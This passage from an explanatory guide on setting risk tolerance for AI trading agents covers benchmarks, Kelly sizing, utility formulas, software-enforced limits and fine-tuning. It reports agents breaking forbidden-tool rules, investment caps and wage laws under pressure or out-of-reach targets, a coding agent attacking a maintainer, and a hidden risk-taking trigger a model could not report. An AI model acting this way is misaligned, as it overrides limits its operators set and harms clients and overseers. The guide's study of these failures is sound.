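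The agent then received up to 12 messages that put increasing pressure on it. Each series of messages used one of six themes: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent, offers of more power, or weak monitoring. For example, a deadline might shrink from more than six months to less than an hour. The senders also became more senior, from automated systems to company executives.

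The table shows the share of scenarios in which agents used the forbidden tool, for five of the 12 models. For the last column, Sehwag and colleagues gave the same tool a harmless-sounding name.

| Model | No pressure | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
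| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% may overstate the effect of the pressure, because each message also gave the agent another chance to break the rule. GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 4.7% of scenarios without pressure. Thirteen independent chances at that rate, one before the messages and one after each, would produce 46.5%, almost exactly the result with pressure. An agent's successive decisions in one scenario are unlikely to be independent, so the extra chances probably contributed less than this. They also can't explain the result for Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which the same calculation gives at most 39%. But the repeated failure of the safe tool could also have pushed that model towards the forbidden one. A control group that received 12 neutral reminders would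 have separated these causes.

The harmless names provide cleaner evidence about wording, since the tool's function and the warnings about it stayed the same. Renaming tools this way, for example from "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode", raised the average rate by 17 points. When asked directly, the models said more than 99% of the time that they weren't allowed to use the harmful tools, so knowing the rule didn't ensure they followed it.

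The messages changed the agent's situation and did not assign it a persona or describe its manner. A shorter deadline or a larger loss gives the agent a kind of reason to act differently that the instruction "be aggressive" does not.

### When a target is enough

An agent can break a rule even when its prompt contains no bold wording or threats. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduced EconSafeBench, a set of 828 cases in which agents do tasks such as trading, setting wages and giving financial advice. The benchmark varies the source of the pressure, which can be the agent's own performance target, a user who asks for a violation, or another party such as a manager or client. It does not vary tone.

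The table shows how often agents broke two of the rules, a cap on how much of a fund they could put into one risky asset and a legal minimum wage. The rates exclude cases in which the agent took no action.

| Model | Cap: target only | Cap: user asks | Wage: target only | Wage: user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
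| o3-mini | 55% | 0% | 3% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 0% | 7% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94% | 0% | 25% | 100% |

Ling and colleagues emphasise the investment cap. No model broke the cap when a user asked it to, but two broke it in more than 90% of cases when they had only a return target. The minimum wage shows the opposite pattern, and across the benchmark, six of the eight models broke more rules when a user asked. A target alone can therefore cause violations that a test based on improper requests would miss, although it is not generally more dangerous than a direct request.

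Prompts for "aggressive" trading agents usually also contain a target, so if such an agent breaks a position limit, the target may be responsible. Goals also made agents gamble longer in the slot machine experiments. Only a comparison with a neutral agent that has the same target could show the effect of the word "aggressive", and none of these benchmarks includes one.

Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods and raised the target every ten. During the first ten periods, all eight models stayed within the investment cap. The target then rose beyond what a permitted trade could achieve, and the average violation rate rose to 87.5%. In matched runs with a fixed target, it stayed at zero. GPT-5.4 had broken the cap in only 2% of the single-decision cases with a target, but it broke the cap every time once the target was out of reach. An operator who had tested it only with an achievable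 target would have had no warning. A limit enforced outside the model could still have blocked the trades.

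## Stating a risk tolerance in numbers and limits

An operator can specify a bet size, a reference gamble or a set of limits instead of writing "be aggressive". These are more precise than an adjective, but each is incomplete, and an agent can still misapply a clear number.

### Bet size

Suppose an agent repeatedly makes even-money bets, where it wins or loses an amount equal to its stake, and it wins 60% of the time. The Kelly rule gives the fraction of capital to stake on each bet for the fastest long-run growth. For even-money bets, this is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, or 60% − 40% = 20%.

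If the agent stakes a share f, a win multiplies its capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. These multipliers compound, so the rule works with the average of their logarithms:

expected log growth per bet = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

The table shows what $100 becomes after 100 bets. The typical result is for 60 wins and 40 losses, and the average is taken over every possible sequence of wins and losses.

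| Stake | Expected log growth per bet | Typical result | Average result | Chance of ever falling to $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | $450 | $724 | 9% to 12% |
| 20% | 0.020 | $749 | $5,050 | 40% to 50% |
| 40% | −0.002 | $78 | about $220,000 | 100%, given enough bets |

"Aggressive" could mean the 20% stake, which makes money grow fastest, or the 40% stake, which is a bigger bet. The 40% stake has by far the highest average final balance because a few very lucky sequences end in enormous fortunes, but the typical player loses money.

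A risk-neutral agent would go even further and bet everything every time, because each dollar staked earns 20 cents on average. Its chance of having any money left after ten bets would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Since many newer models choose by expected value when they know the odds, "maximize expected value" is a dangerous instruction for repeated bets unless something else caps the stake.

The Kelly rule also needs an accurate estimate of the odds. If the true chance of winning is 55% rather than the estimated 60%, the best stake is 10%, and an agent that still stakes 20% has an expected growth of almost zero. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, lists sensitivity to estimation error and overaggressive sizing among the main difficulties of such methods. A common compromise is to stake half the Kelly amount, which gives up only a quarter of the growth if the 60% estimate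 is right and keeps growth positive if the true figure is 55%.

The last column of the table shows why growth alone isn't enough to choose a stake. At the 20% stake, the average of 1 divided by capital stays the same from one bet to the next, because 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1. When a player's capital first falls to half or slightly below, 1 divided by capital is 2 to 2.5 times its starting value. For players who never fall that far, it eventually shrinks toward zero as their capital grows. For the average to stay the same, 40% to 50% of players must lose at least half their starting money at some point. Many operators who want fast growth would not accept that, so they should state how large a fall they can accept as well as how much to bet.

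### A reference gamble

An operator who can't specify every bet might describe a risk attitude with an example, such as "You would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10." Zhu and colleagues used this coin toss in the risk-averse prompt that lowered models' bids. The example sets an exact price for one gamble, but the agent needs some formula to extend it to others, and the choice of formula matters a great deal.

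With constant relative risk aversion and no other wealth, the calculation used for the 20-token gamble gives 1−γ = ln 0.5 / ln 0.4 ≈ 0.76, so γ is about 0.24, which is mild risk aversion. The answer again depends on wealth, and an agent that also counts $1,000 already in the account would need a γ of about 83 to value the coin toss at $4.

Another common formula is constant absolute risk aversion, in which wealth has no effect on the choice:

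u(x) = −e^(−ax)

Here a larger a means more risk aversion. Setting the utility of $4 equal to the average utility of $0 and $10 gives:

e^(−4a) = 0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−10a)

a ≈ 0.0822

Now offer this agent an even chance of losing L dollars or gaining G dollars. It accepts only if:

0.5 × e^(aL) + 0.5 × e^(−aG) < 1

A larger prize shrinks the second term towards zero but can't make it negative. The agent therefore refuses the bet once the first term reaches 1, at L = ln 2 / 0.0822, or about $8.43. It would turn down an even chance of losing $9 or gaining a billion dollars. It would also take a sure $4 over any lottery with less than a 28% chance of winning, however large the prize. Rabin cites a similar case from 1988, in which someone considers an even chance of $0 or $21 worth $7.

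Changing the formula doesn't solve the problem. The agent with $1,000 and a γ of 83 refuses any even-odds bet that risks more than about $8.46. Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) proves a general version of this result, known as the calibration theorem. Suppose someone who maximizes the expected utility of their wealth would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth. They must then also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount.

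This is because someone who refuses must value the next $110 no more than the last $100, so an extra dollar loses at least an eleventh of its value for every $210 of additional wealth. By the time they are $10,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth about 1% as much as before. Adding up these shrinking values gives a finite total, even for an infinite prize.

The theorem depends on applying utility to total wealth. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) describes Cox and Sadiraj's argument in reply that the problem disappears if utility applies to income from the gamble instead. The agent with a γ of 0.24 and no other wealth shows how this can work, because a large enough prize will always make it accept a gamble. But its formula doesn't work for losses, and judging every gamble separately ignores how gains and losses add up over many trades.

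An operator who uses a reference gamble should therefore state the wealth it assumes and the range of stakes it covers. For example, the prompt could include, "The account holds $50,000. For trades that could change its value by up to $10,000, treat an even chance of gaining $10,000 or nothing as worth about $4,550." This implies a γ of about 2. An agent with this γ would risk $1,000 at even odds for a gain of $1,042 or more, so it is almost risk-neutral about small trades. But it would refuse to risk half the account on a coin toss, however large the possible gain. An operator with similar preferences could simply tell the agent to choose small trades by expected profit, and use limits to control large losses.

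### Capacity, tolerance and limits

Banks have long had to turn a general attitude to risk into instructions that traders can follow. In 2013 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, published *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework*. The document distinguishes risk capacity, risk appetite and risk limits, which an instruction like "be aggressive" does not separate. Risk capacity is the most risk an institution can take before it breaches constraints such as its obligations to depositors. Risk appetite is the amount and types of risk it is willing to take within that capacity. Risk limits divide this amount among business lines, types of risk and concentrations.

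The Board avoids the term "risk tolerance" and uses "risk appetite" for what we have been calling the operator's or user's risk tolerance. Under either name, it is useful to distinguish it from capacity. Suppose a client has $50,000 to invest but needs $35,000 of it for a house next year. Their capacity for loss is $15,000, however much risk they are willing to take. The "aggressive" portfolio in the Charles Schwab table had a maximum loss of 44.4%, which would be $22,200 here. This client therefore can't afford a portfolio that is "aggressive" in the standard sense, even if they ask for one.

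If the client is willing to lose $10,000 over the year, the operator has to translate this tolerance into limits that an agent or a program can check. The table lists some possible limits.

| Type of limit | Example | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum loss | Lose no more than $10,000 | Prices can jump past the limit before a sale goes through |
| Position size | Put no more than $5,000 into one company | Several similar companies can fall together |
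| Drawdown (fall from a peak) | Stop buying when the account is 10% below its highest value | The agent may also miss the recovery |
| Probability of ruin | Keep the chance of losing $10,000 this year below 5% | The estimate may be wrong, and one year's result can't confirm it |
| Reversibility | Ask before doing anything that an ordinary trade can't undo | The agent may misjudge what it can undo |

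The Board recommends considering how risks interact, which matters even in a small account. Eight positions of $5,000 each comply with the position limit, but if all eight stocks fall by 25%, the client loses the full $10,000. A cap on each position also doesn't limit how many bets an agent makes over time. One of Lee and colleagues' slot machine agents went bankrupt this way despite a cap.

Limits on money do not cover other kinds of harm. The coding agent that attacked a software maintainer could have done it without spending anything. The Financial Stability Board asks institutions to also address reputation and conduct risks, and to make limits measurable even when they are based on qualitative judgements. For an agent, this could mean a list of actions that need approval, such as publishing a post or contacting a regulator.

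Operators also need to specify when an agent should stop and ask. "Ask if you are unsure" relies on the agent recognising that it is in trouble, and models seem to do this poorly. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier agents in four environments and found them consistently overoptimistic. The agents kept spending on tasks they were unlikely to complete instead of alerting the user early. More capable agents were only somewhat better at judging their budgets (a correlation of about 0.35). An event that software can detect, such as a $5,000 loss or an order above a certain size, is a more reliable trigger.

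### Whose tolerance counts

So far, we have assumed that the limits should reflect the client's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss three views, set out by the philosopher Thoma, about how to take risks for someone else. On the deferential view, the decision-maker should adopt that person's attitude as far as possible. On the required view, some other standard, such as a theory of rational choice or a legal duty, determines the right attitude. On the permissive view, any reasonable attitude is acceptable, including the decision-maker's own.

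A user may not have a single attitude to risk for an agent to copy, even when it seems natural for the agent to defer to them. Someone might want both to avoid losses this year and to be sure of having enough money at retirement. The first preference favours safe investments, while the second may favour riskier ones with higher average returns. A limit such as "Lose no more than $10,000" therefore needs to specify a time period.

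An agent also shouldn't copy every attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose owner likes to drive 30 miles per hour over the limit. They also cite Buchak's argument that an agent acting for several people, or for someone whose attitude is unknown, should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. This protects cautious people but can greatly reduce growth for bolder ones.

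People also disagree about whether caution is only a strategy for getting money or an objection to risk itself, and the answer affects how to judge an agent's results. Suppose a financial adviser makes a reckless bet with a cautious client's savings, and it pays off. The client has lost something they valued only if they object to the risk itself. An operator who thinks the risk itself matters should record a breach of a limit even when the trade makes a profit.

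Capacity and tolerance can be combined without fully settling this debate. The client's circumstances and the operator's legal duties set ceilings on risk, the client states a tolerance, and the lowest figure applies. This defers to the client only in part, because the client can always choose less risk but can be overruled when asking for more.

### Limits in the prompt and limits in software

An operator can write a limit in the prompt and rely on the agent to follow it, or have a separate program block any action that would break it. The evidence favours using a program for important limits.

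*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran five models on simulated accounts at live market prices for about 30 days in April and May 2026. The agents traded US stocks and cryptocurrencies, with a decision round every four hours. Their prompt contained hard rules, such as limits on borrowing and on how much they could put into one asset, as well as softer preferences. The table shows the share of rounds in which each agent kept every hard rule.

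| Model | Rounds with no breach | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.7% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.4% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 61.3% | 4.4% |

Even the best agent broke a hard rule in about one round in nine. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 made almost the same profit but had very different compliance records, so profit did not indicate how often an agent broke the rules.

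Many of the breaches involved the limit on a single asset, often because the agents made arithmetic mistakes when combining existing holdings, new orders and price changes, rather than because they disregarded the rule. Suppose the limit is 25% of a $10,000 account, and an agent with $2,000 in one stock buys another $400. The order is 4% of the account and brings the holding to 24%, which is within the limit. But if the stock then rises by 10%, the holding becomes $2,640 out of $10,240, or 25.8%. A simple program can do this calculation correctly every time.

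The prompt also told the agents that profit was their "primary mission" and to "seek alpha aggressively" (alpha means returns above the market's) within the rules. Zhao and colleagues did not test a version without this wording, so we can't tell whether it caused any breaches.

Their rules also show that numerical limits can conflict. One preference discouraged trades below 10% of the account, but its exception referred to a 1% threshold. Another was for agents to spread any change of more than 10% over several rounds. An agent that wanted to move 15% would have to make at least one trade of 7.5% or less, which the first preference discouraged.

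An experiment with a token budget gives a cleaner comparison between stating a limit and enforcing it. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, repair short programs under five conditions, with 544 runs each. The limit was 1,532 tokens.

| Condition | Average tokens used | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10,088 | 73.5% |
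| Limit stated but not enforced | 9,281 | 76.5% |
| Limit enforced but not stated | 630 | 53.5% |
| Limit enforced, with an irrelevant sentence | 602 | 60.7% |
| Limit enforced and stated | 609 | 57.9% |

When the prompt only stated the limit, the agent used six times that many tokens on average. Most of those tokens came from the 22% of runs that continued until they hit a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens. As in Lin and colleagues' experiments, the main problem seems to have been that the agent persisted with tasks that were going badly.

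Enforcing the limit kept average spending well below it, but the share of programs the agent repaired was 20 percentage points lower than with no limit, because the limit also stopped some runs that would have succeeded. Telling the agent about the enforced limit gave no clear benefit over the irrelevant sentence. This may not hold for stronger models or for limits that are easier to plan around. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* that small models can also improve when training penalises overspending.

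*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a program that checks every order an agent places in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The program limits the size of each trade, the total amount at risk, and the amount bet on any one event, even across different contracts. It also closes positions that lose too much and blocks new ones after a large drawdown. When it rejects an order, it gives a reason that the operator can review.

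Software limits can fail too. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, describes a program that receives the cost of each model call only after the call returns. It can't block the call that exceeds the budget, only the next one. Trading software should therefore check each order against the limit before sending it.

Someone can also switch the limit off by mistake. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) report that their own company's agents kept within a limit of five open positions in 23 of 24 runs. But a configuration setting disabled the software's automatic stop-losses from 13 to 25 August 2026. Bitcoin had its two largest daily rises of the study in that period, when agents betting on a fall would have needed the protection most. Operators should test that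 a limit still blocks a forbidden order, especially after changing the system.

### One instruction rewritten

Suppose the original prompt says only "Manage this client's account aggressively." For the client with $50,000, an operator could replace it with the following text:

> Manage a $50,000 account for the next 12 months. The client wants growth and accepts a total loss of up to $10,000. Choose trades by their expected profit after fees. Within the limits below, do not give up expected profit just to reduce uncertainty. If no trade has a positive expected profit, do not trade. Buy only shares listed on US exchanges. Do not borrow, sell short or use options. Hold at most $5,000 in any company, $10,000 in any industry and $40,000 in shares overall. Before each order, check that it would keep total holdings within these limits at current prices. If a price rise takes a holding over a limit,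 buy no more of it and report it. Open no new positions and ask the account manager if the account falls 10% below its highest closing value, if you cannot confirm the current holdings, or if these instructions conflict. Also ask before any action that an ordinary trade cannot undo, including any message to someone outside the firm. While you wait, keep the existing holdings. The trading software rejects orders that break a limit. Do not split or change an order to avoid a rejection. If the account falls to $42,000, the software sells all shares and trading ends. These instructions affect only the choice of trades. Complete every compliance check and write reports in the firm's usual neutral style. A profit target does not override a limit, and only the account manager can change the limits.

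The software starts selling when the loss is $2,000 short of the maximum because prices may keep falling during the sale. If the account then holds $32,000 in shares and $10,000 in cash, share prices can drop a further 6% before the client has lost $10,000. A sudden crash could still push the loss past the limit. The last paragraph specifies ordinary behaviour for the agent to follow elsewhere because Ren and colleagues found that limiting a persona's scope worked better with a stated default.

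This text is much longer than the original, mostly because it spells out decisions that the adjective left to the model. It could still have unexpected effects. In Okada and colleagues' foraging game, for example, a persona whose goal was the highest average payoff made agents more cautious.

### Testing a wording before use

An operator can compare candidate wordings on sample decisions before giving the agent any real money or access:

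1. **Write the decisions and the intended answers first.** Take them from the agent's real task. Include ordinary trades, cases where the agent should ask, and choices that the instruction shouldn't affect, such as whether to complete a compliance check. Deciding the answers in advance makes it possible to calculate the instruction's gain.

2. **Add cases on both sides of each limit.** For a $5,000 position limit, offer trades that would bring the holding to $4,900 and to $5,100. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) uses a similar method, moving an agent's stated budget across a threshold to see whether its choice of tools changes. To measure an attitude rather than a limit, use a series of sure amounts against one gamble, as Mikaelson and colleagues did, and find where the agent switches.

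3. **Compare each wording with a placebo.** Run the agent with no risk instruction, with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, with the old adjective and with each candidate. In Nabi and colleagues' experiment, an irrelevant sentence raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points when the software enforced the limit silently. A test without a placebo could mistake such an effect for the effect of the wording.

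4. **Vary details that shouldn't matter.** Swap the order of the options, reword the market information and repeat each prompt. If the choice changes as much between these versions as it does between candidate wordings, the test can't show which wording is better.

5. **Let the agent act in a simulation.** Give it the tools it will use and score its orders, not its explanations. Zhu and colleagues found that some prompts changed models' stated plans without detectably improving their bids, while others improved the bids without a matching improvement in the plans. Include long runs with a series of losses and a profit target that the agent can't reach within the limits.

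6. **Test the software separately.** Send it forbidden orders directly and check that it blocks them. When testing the wording, record the orders it rejects as well as the trades it allows, because a blocked order is still evidence that the agent misunderstood or ignored the prompt.

7. **Set the pass mark in advance and run enough trials.** If an agent breaks a limit in 1% of decisions, a test of 20 independent decisions has only an 18% chance of revealing it. A test of 300 has a 95% chance. Even that may be too few for an agent that will make thousands of decisions, which is another reason to enforce the most important limits in software.

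8. **Check the winner on new decisions, and repeat the test after any change.** A wording chosen from many candidates may have done well partly by luck. A new model, a new tool or a much larger account can also change how the agent responds to the same words.

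## Setting risk attitude with examples or fine-tuning

An operator can give the agent sample choices in the prompt, or train it on thousands of them, instead of describing a risk tolerance. Wang and colleagues tried both methods with the six small open models from their questionnaire experiment. Putting examples in the prompt did not work, but training did.

### From a utility function to sample choices

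The operator's attitude to risk is first represented by a target utility function. A program then generates random pairs of lotteries and records which one an agent with that utility function would choose. Suppose lottery A has equal chances of paying $900 or $100, and lottery B has equal chances of paying $580 or $320. The averages are $500 and $450, so a risk-neutral agent chooses A. With logarithmic utility, u(x) = ln x, which is constant relative risk aversion with γ = 1, the certainty equivalents are √(900 × 100) = $300 for A and √(580 × 320) ≈ $431 for B, so the program usually records "B".

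It doesn't always do so, because Wang and colleagues added some randomness:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(U_A − U_B)))

Here U is a lottery's expected utility, and k sets how consistently the target chooses the lottery with the higher U. Because its choices are partly random, even a program that knows the logarithmic target exactly predicts only 94.3% of them, which is the ceiling for any trained model.

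### Examples in the prompt

Wang and colleagues put up to 40 of these choices in the prompt and told the model to follow the risk attitude shown in those examples. Adding more examples did not bring the model's choices closer to the target's.

One likely reason is that each example contains little information. A choice of B in the pair above suggests only that γ is above about 0.29, the value at which the two lotteries are equally good. When one lottery is much better on average, almost every attitude leads to the same choice, so the example shows almost nothing about γ. A statistician could still estimate γ roughly from 40 choices, but this takes a lot of calculation, and the models had little room for it, as with the questionnaire.

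A model that reasons at length or runs code would probably do better, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of this test on a 2026 frontier model. The nearest evidence is *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), which used four open models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. Dhoot and colleagues wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character that included an exact target, constant absolute risk aversion with a = 0.01 per dollar. All four models followed these descriptions well when given them in the system prompt. Some descriptions also contained two or four worked gambles. When Dhoot and colleagues trained the models to behave as if the description were always present, the models usually matched the target less closely if the description included gambles. Stating the formula may therefore be more useful than illustrating it, although the paper did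 not test examples alone.

Agreement with a formula is not always desirable. In one test question, the agent has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles:

- **First gamble:** an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything.
- **Second gamble:** a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything.

The target chooses the first, although the second is worth about $665,000 more on average. It rates each gamble as bad as a certain loss of more than $69,800, so it would refuse both if it could. The same problem arises when using a formula fitted to a $10 coin toss to make choices about much larger sums.

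Dhoot and colleagues want such extreme caution as a safeguard against AIs with bad goals. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that such an AI would be less dangerous if it preferred a likely, modest payment to a small chance of successful rebellion. An operator with a trading account would want much milder risk aversion.

### Two ways to fine-tune

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model on new examples, which changes its behaviour without adding text to the prompt. Wang and colleagues compared two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees a pair of lotteries and learns to give the target's answer. Training is meant to reduce the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that answer. Raising p from 60% to 90% lowers the loss from 0.51 to 0.11.

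The second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses both the target's answer and the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a simpler way to train models on human preferences than reinforcement learning. Its loss is:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(y)/p(n)) − ln(p₀(y)/p₀(n))])

Here y is the target's answer, n is the other answer, p is the probability from the model in training, and p₀ is the probability from the original model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's odds in favour of y rise above the original model's odds. Suppose β = 1 and the original model gives y a probability of 40%, so the odds are 2 to 3. If training raises the probability to 80%, the odds become 4 to 1, six times the original odds. The loss falls from ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to −ln(6/7) ≈ 0.15. With a larger β, a smaller change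 in the odds reduces the loss by the same amount.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on new pairs of lotteries. The second column shows the value of lottery A, the even chance of $900 or $100, under each target.

| Target | Value of lottery A | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking (γ = −5) | $802 | 92.3% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Constant absolute risk aversion, weak | $468 | 73.0% | 92.1% | 98.7% |
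| Prospect theory, reference point $500 | $407 | 85.2% | 92.6% | 94.7% |
| Slightly risk-averse (γ = 0.71) | $356 | 83.5% | 92.8% | 96.8% |
| Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) | $300 | 83.4% | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| Constant absolute risk aversion, strong | $186 | 68.0% | 90.9% | 98.6% |

With DPO, the same model came within 8 percentage points of the ceiling for six very different attitudes. No adjective has set risk attitude nearly as precisely. Still, agreement can overstate how well the model learned an attitude, because in many pairs almost any attitude would favour the same lottery. A model could match 92% of choices and still have a noticeably wrong γ. Fitting a curve to the trained model's choices would have shown how close its attitude was to the target.

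In Wang and colleagues' tests, DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. This may not be a general advantage, because both methods had similar settings, which might have suited one better than the other. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and tested it on gambles with astronomically large stakes. The share of safe choices rose from 2% to about 70% with supervised fine-tuning and to 52% with DPO. Their supervised examples included worked answers, whereas Wang and colleagues' examples gave only a letter as the answer.

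*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) also describes training a chosen risk attitude into a model. An open model had to pick assets described by their expected return and standard deviation, and after fine-tuning, its choices closely matched preset levels of risk aversion.

### How far the training carries over

Agreement fell when Wang and colleagues offered four lotteries instead of two. For the logarithmic target, the DPO-trained Llama model matched 77.8% of choices, down from 92.2%, and more than half of this drop came from the ceiling falling to 86.2%. The result for the risk-seeking target is more worrying because agreement fell from 98.3% to 82.6% even though the ceiling stayed above 99%. The model may have learned a shortcut for comparing two options rather than a way to value each one.

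The training also had less effect on attitudes to non-financial risks. Wang and colleagues gave the DOSPERT questionnaire to three DPO-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The version trained to be risk-seeking scored highest on financial risk-taking, but the gaps between versions were much smaller for ethical, health, recreational and social risks. Half of the financial questions are about betting a day's income, so they closely resemble the training data.

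Even on questions about money, the effect could be small. On the Grable-Lytton questionnaire, the risk-seeking target raised the Llama model's score from 25.64 to 28.92, compared with 42.15 for the aggressive personas. An agent that values lottery A at $802 should score much higher than 28.92.

An operator who wants bolder or more cautious advice may gain little from training a model on lotteries. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, compared 54 models on surveys, lotteries and real dilemmas that people had written, such as whether to start a new career. Models with riskier survey answers gave riskier advice, but lottery choices did not predict the advice. Because the study compared different models, it doesn't show whether changing one model's lottery choices would change its advice.

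Dhoot and colleagues found that when they replaced the list of options with a budget to divide freely, models trained on lottery answers often replied in their training template and put the whole budget into the gamble. They also tested choices made through tool calls, choices within a larger task, and odds described in words such as "likely". Across these four formats, the best Qwen models trained on a character description matched the target in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained on lottery answers. Training on a character description gave the Gemma models no such advantage, and the largest of them was too cautious on every question that tested the exact degree of risk aversion.

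### Steering with the model's own gambles

An operator with access to a model's internals can also change its risk attitude with a steering vector. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built one from the choices of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in three steps:

1. The model chose between two gambles with different chances of paying $0, $50 or $100. The chosen gamble stayed, and a new random one replaced the other. After 3,000 choices, the gambles that the model had kept most often showed which kinds it preferred.
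2. The researchers recorded the model's activations as it judged how appealing each gamble was.
3. They fitted a regression that predicted the preferences from the activations, and used its coefficients as the steering vector.

They then tested the vector on four choices, including one between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Adding the vector made the model choose the risky option more often, and subtracting it made the model choose that option less often. A vector built from words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect. This fits Kocielnik and colleagues' later finding that vectors from a model's own choices change its choices more than vectors from descriptions do.

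The vector may not represent risk attitude specifically. Almost any decision-maker prefers a gamble with a higher chance of $100, so the regression could have found a general signal for how attractive a gamble is. The researchers also selected the best layer for each vector using the same four choices they report, which probably makes the effects look larger.

Besides affecting gambles, the vector changed how risky the model rated 150 real activities, including cheating on an exam. When steered toward risk-seeking, the model more often used phrases such as "a minor offense" when writing about these activities. An operator who only wanted larger bets would not want the agent to take misconduct less seriously.

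### When a model learns that it is bold

Fine-tuning can have similarly broad effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose the risky option in a variety of scenarios, without labeling it as risky. The models then described themselves as risk-taking when asked, so they had apparently learned something more general than which answers to give.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated this training with Gemma 3 12B and found that fine-tuning had added nearly the same vector to the model's activations whatever text it was given, even a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In a model trained to choose safely, the words most closely associated with this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". A steering vector trained directly for the task produced the self-descriptions at least as well as fine-tuning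 did. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extended the analysis to models trained to write insecure code or to play a word game.

If training makes a model bolder in general, a trading agent could also become bolder about compliance. But a model that describes itself as bold won't necessarily act boldly elsewhere, and the small questionnaire changes in Wang, Li and Chen's experiment suggest that the effect depends on the training data. Training a model to always choose the risky option in varied scenarios teaches it a simple trait, while training it to choose between numerical lotteries using a formula mostly teaches it a calculation. Dhoot and colleagues' character training, which used varied situations, had the side effect of strengthening all four models' preference for immediate rewards over later ones.

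A model's self-description also doesn't reliably show what it has learned. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Gemma did this almost perfectly on new examples but could not report that it had a trigger.

### Cost, precision and reversibility

Fine-tuning costs more than writing a prompt, but the examples cost almost nothing once the operator has a utility function. Wang, Li and Chen also reduced the cost by using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged. An operator can undo the training by removing these weights, which is as easy as deleting a sentence from a prompt. Changing the risk tolerance is harder because each new level requires another round of training and testing. Steering vectors are easier to adjust because the operator can change their strength at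 any time, but most operators can't use them.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a risk setting that users can change without retraining. The setting controls how strongly the model avoids rare but severely harmful replies, so it would need adapting for financial choices.

An operator who has written down a utility function doesn't need to train a model for choices with known odds and payoffs. The agent can instead call a short program that calculates the expected utility of each option and picks the highest. Training is more useful when the agent has to judge the odds itself, but the evidence for lottery training is weakest in those cases.
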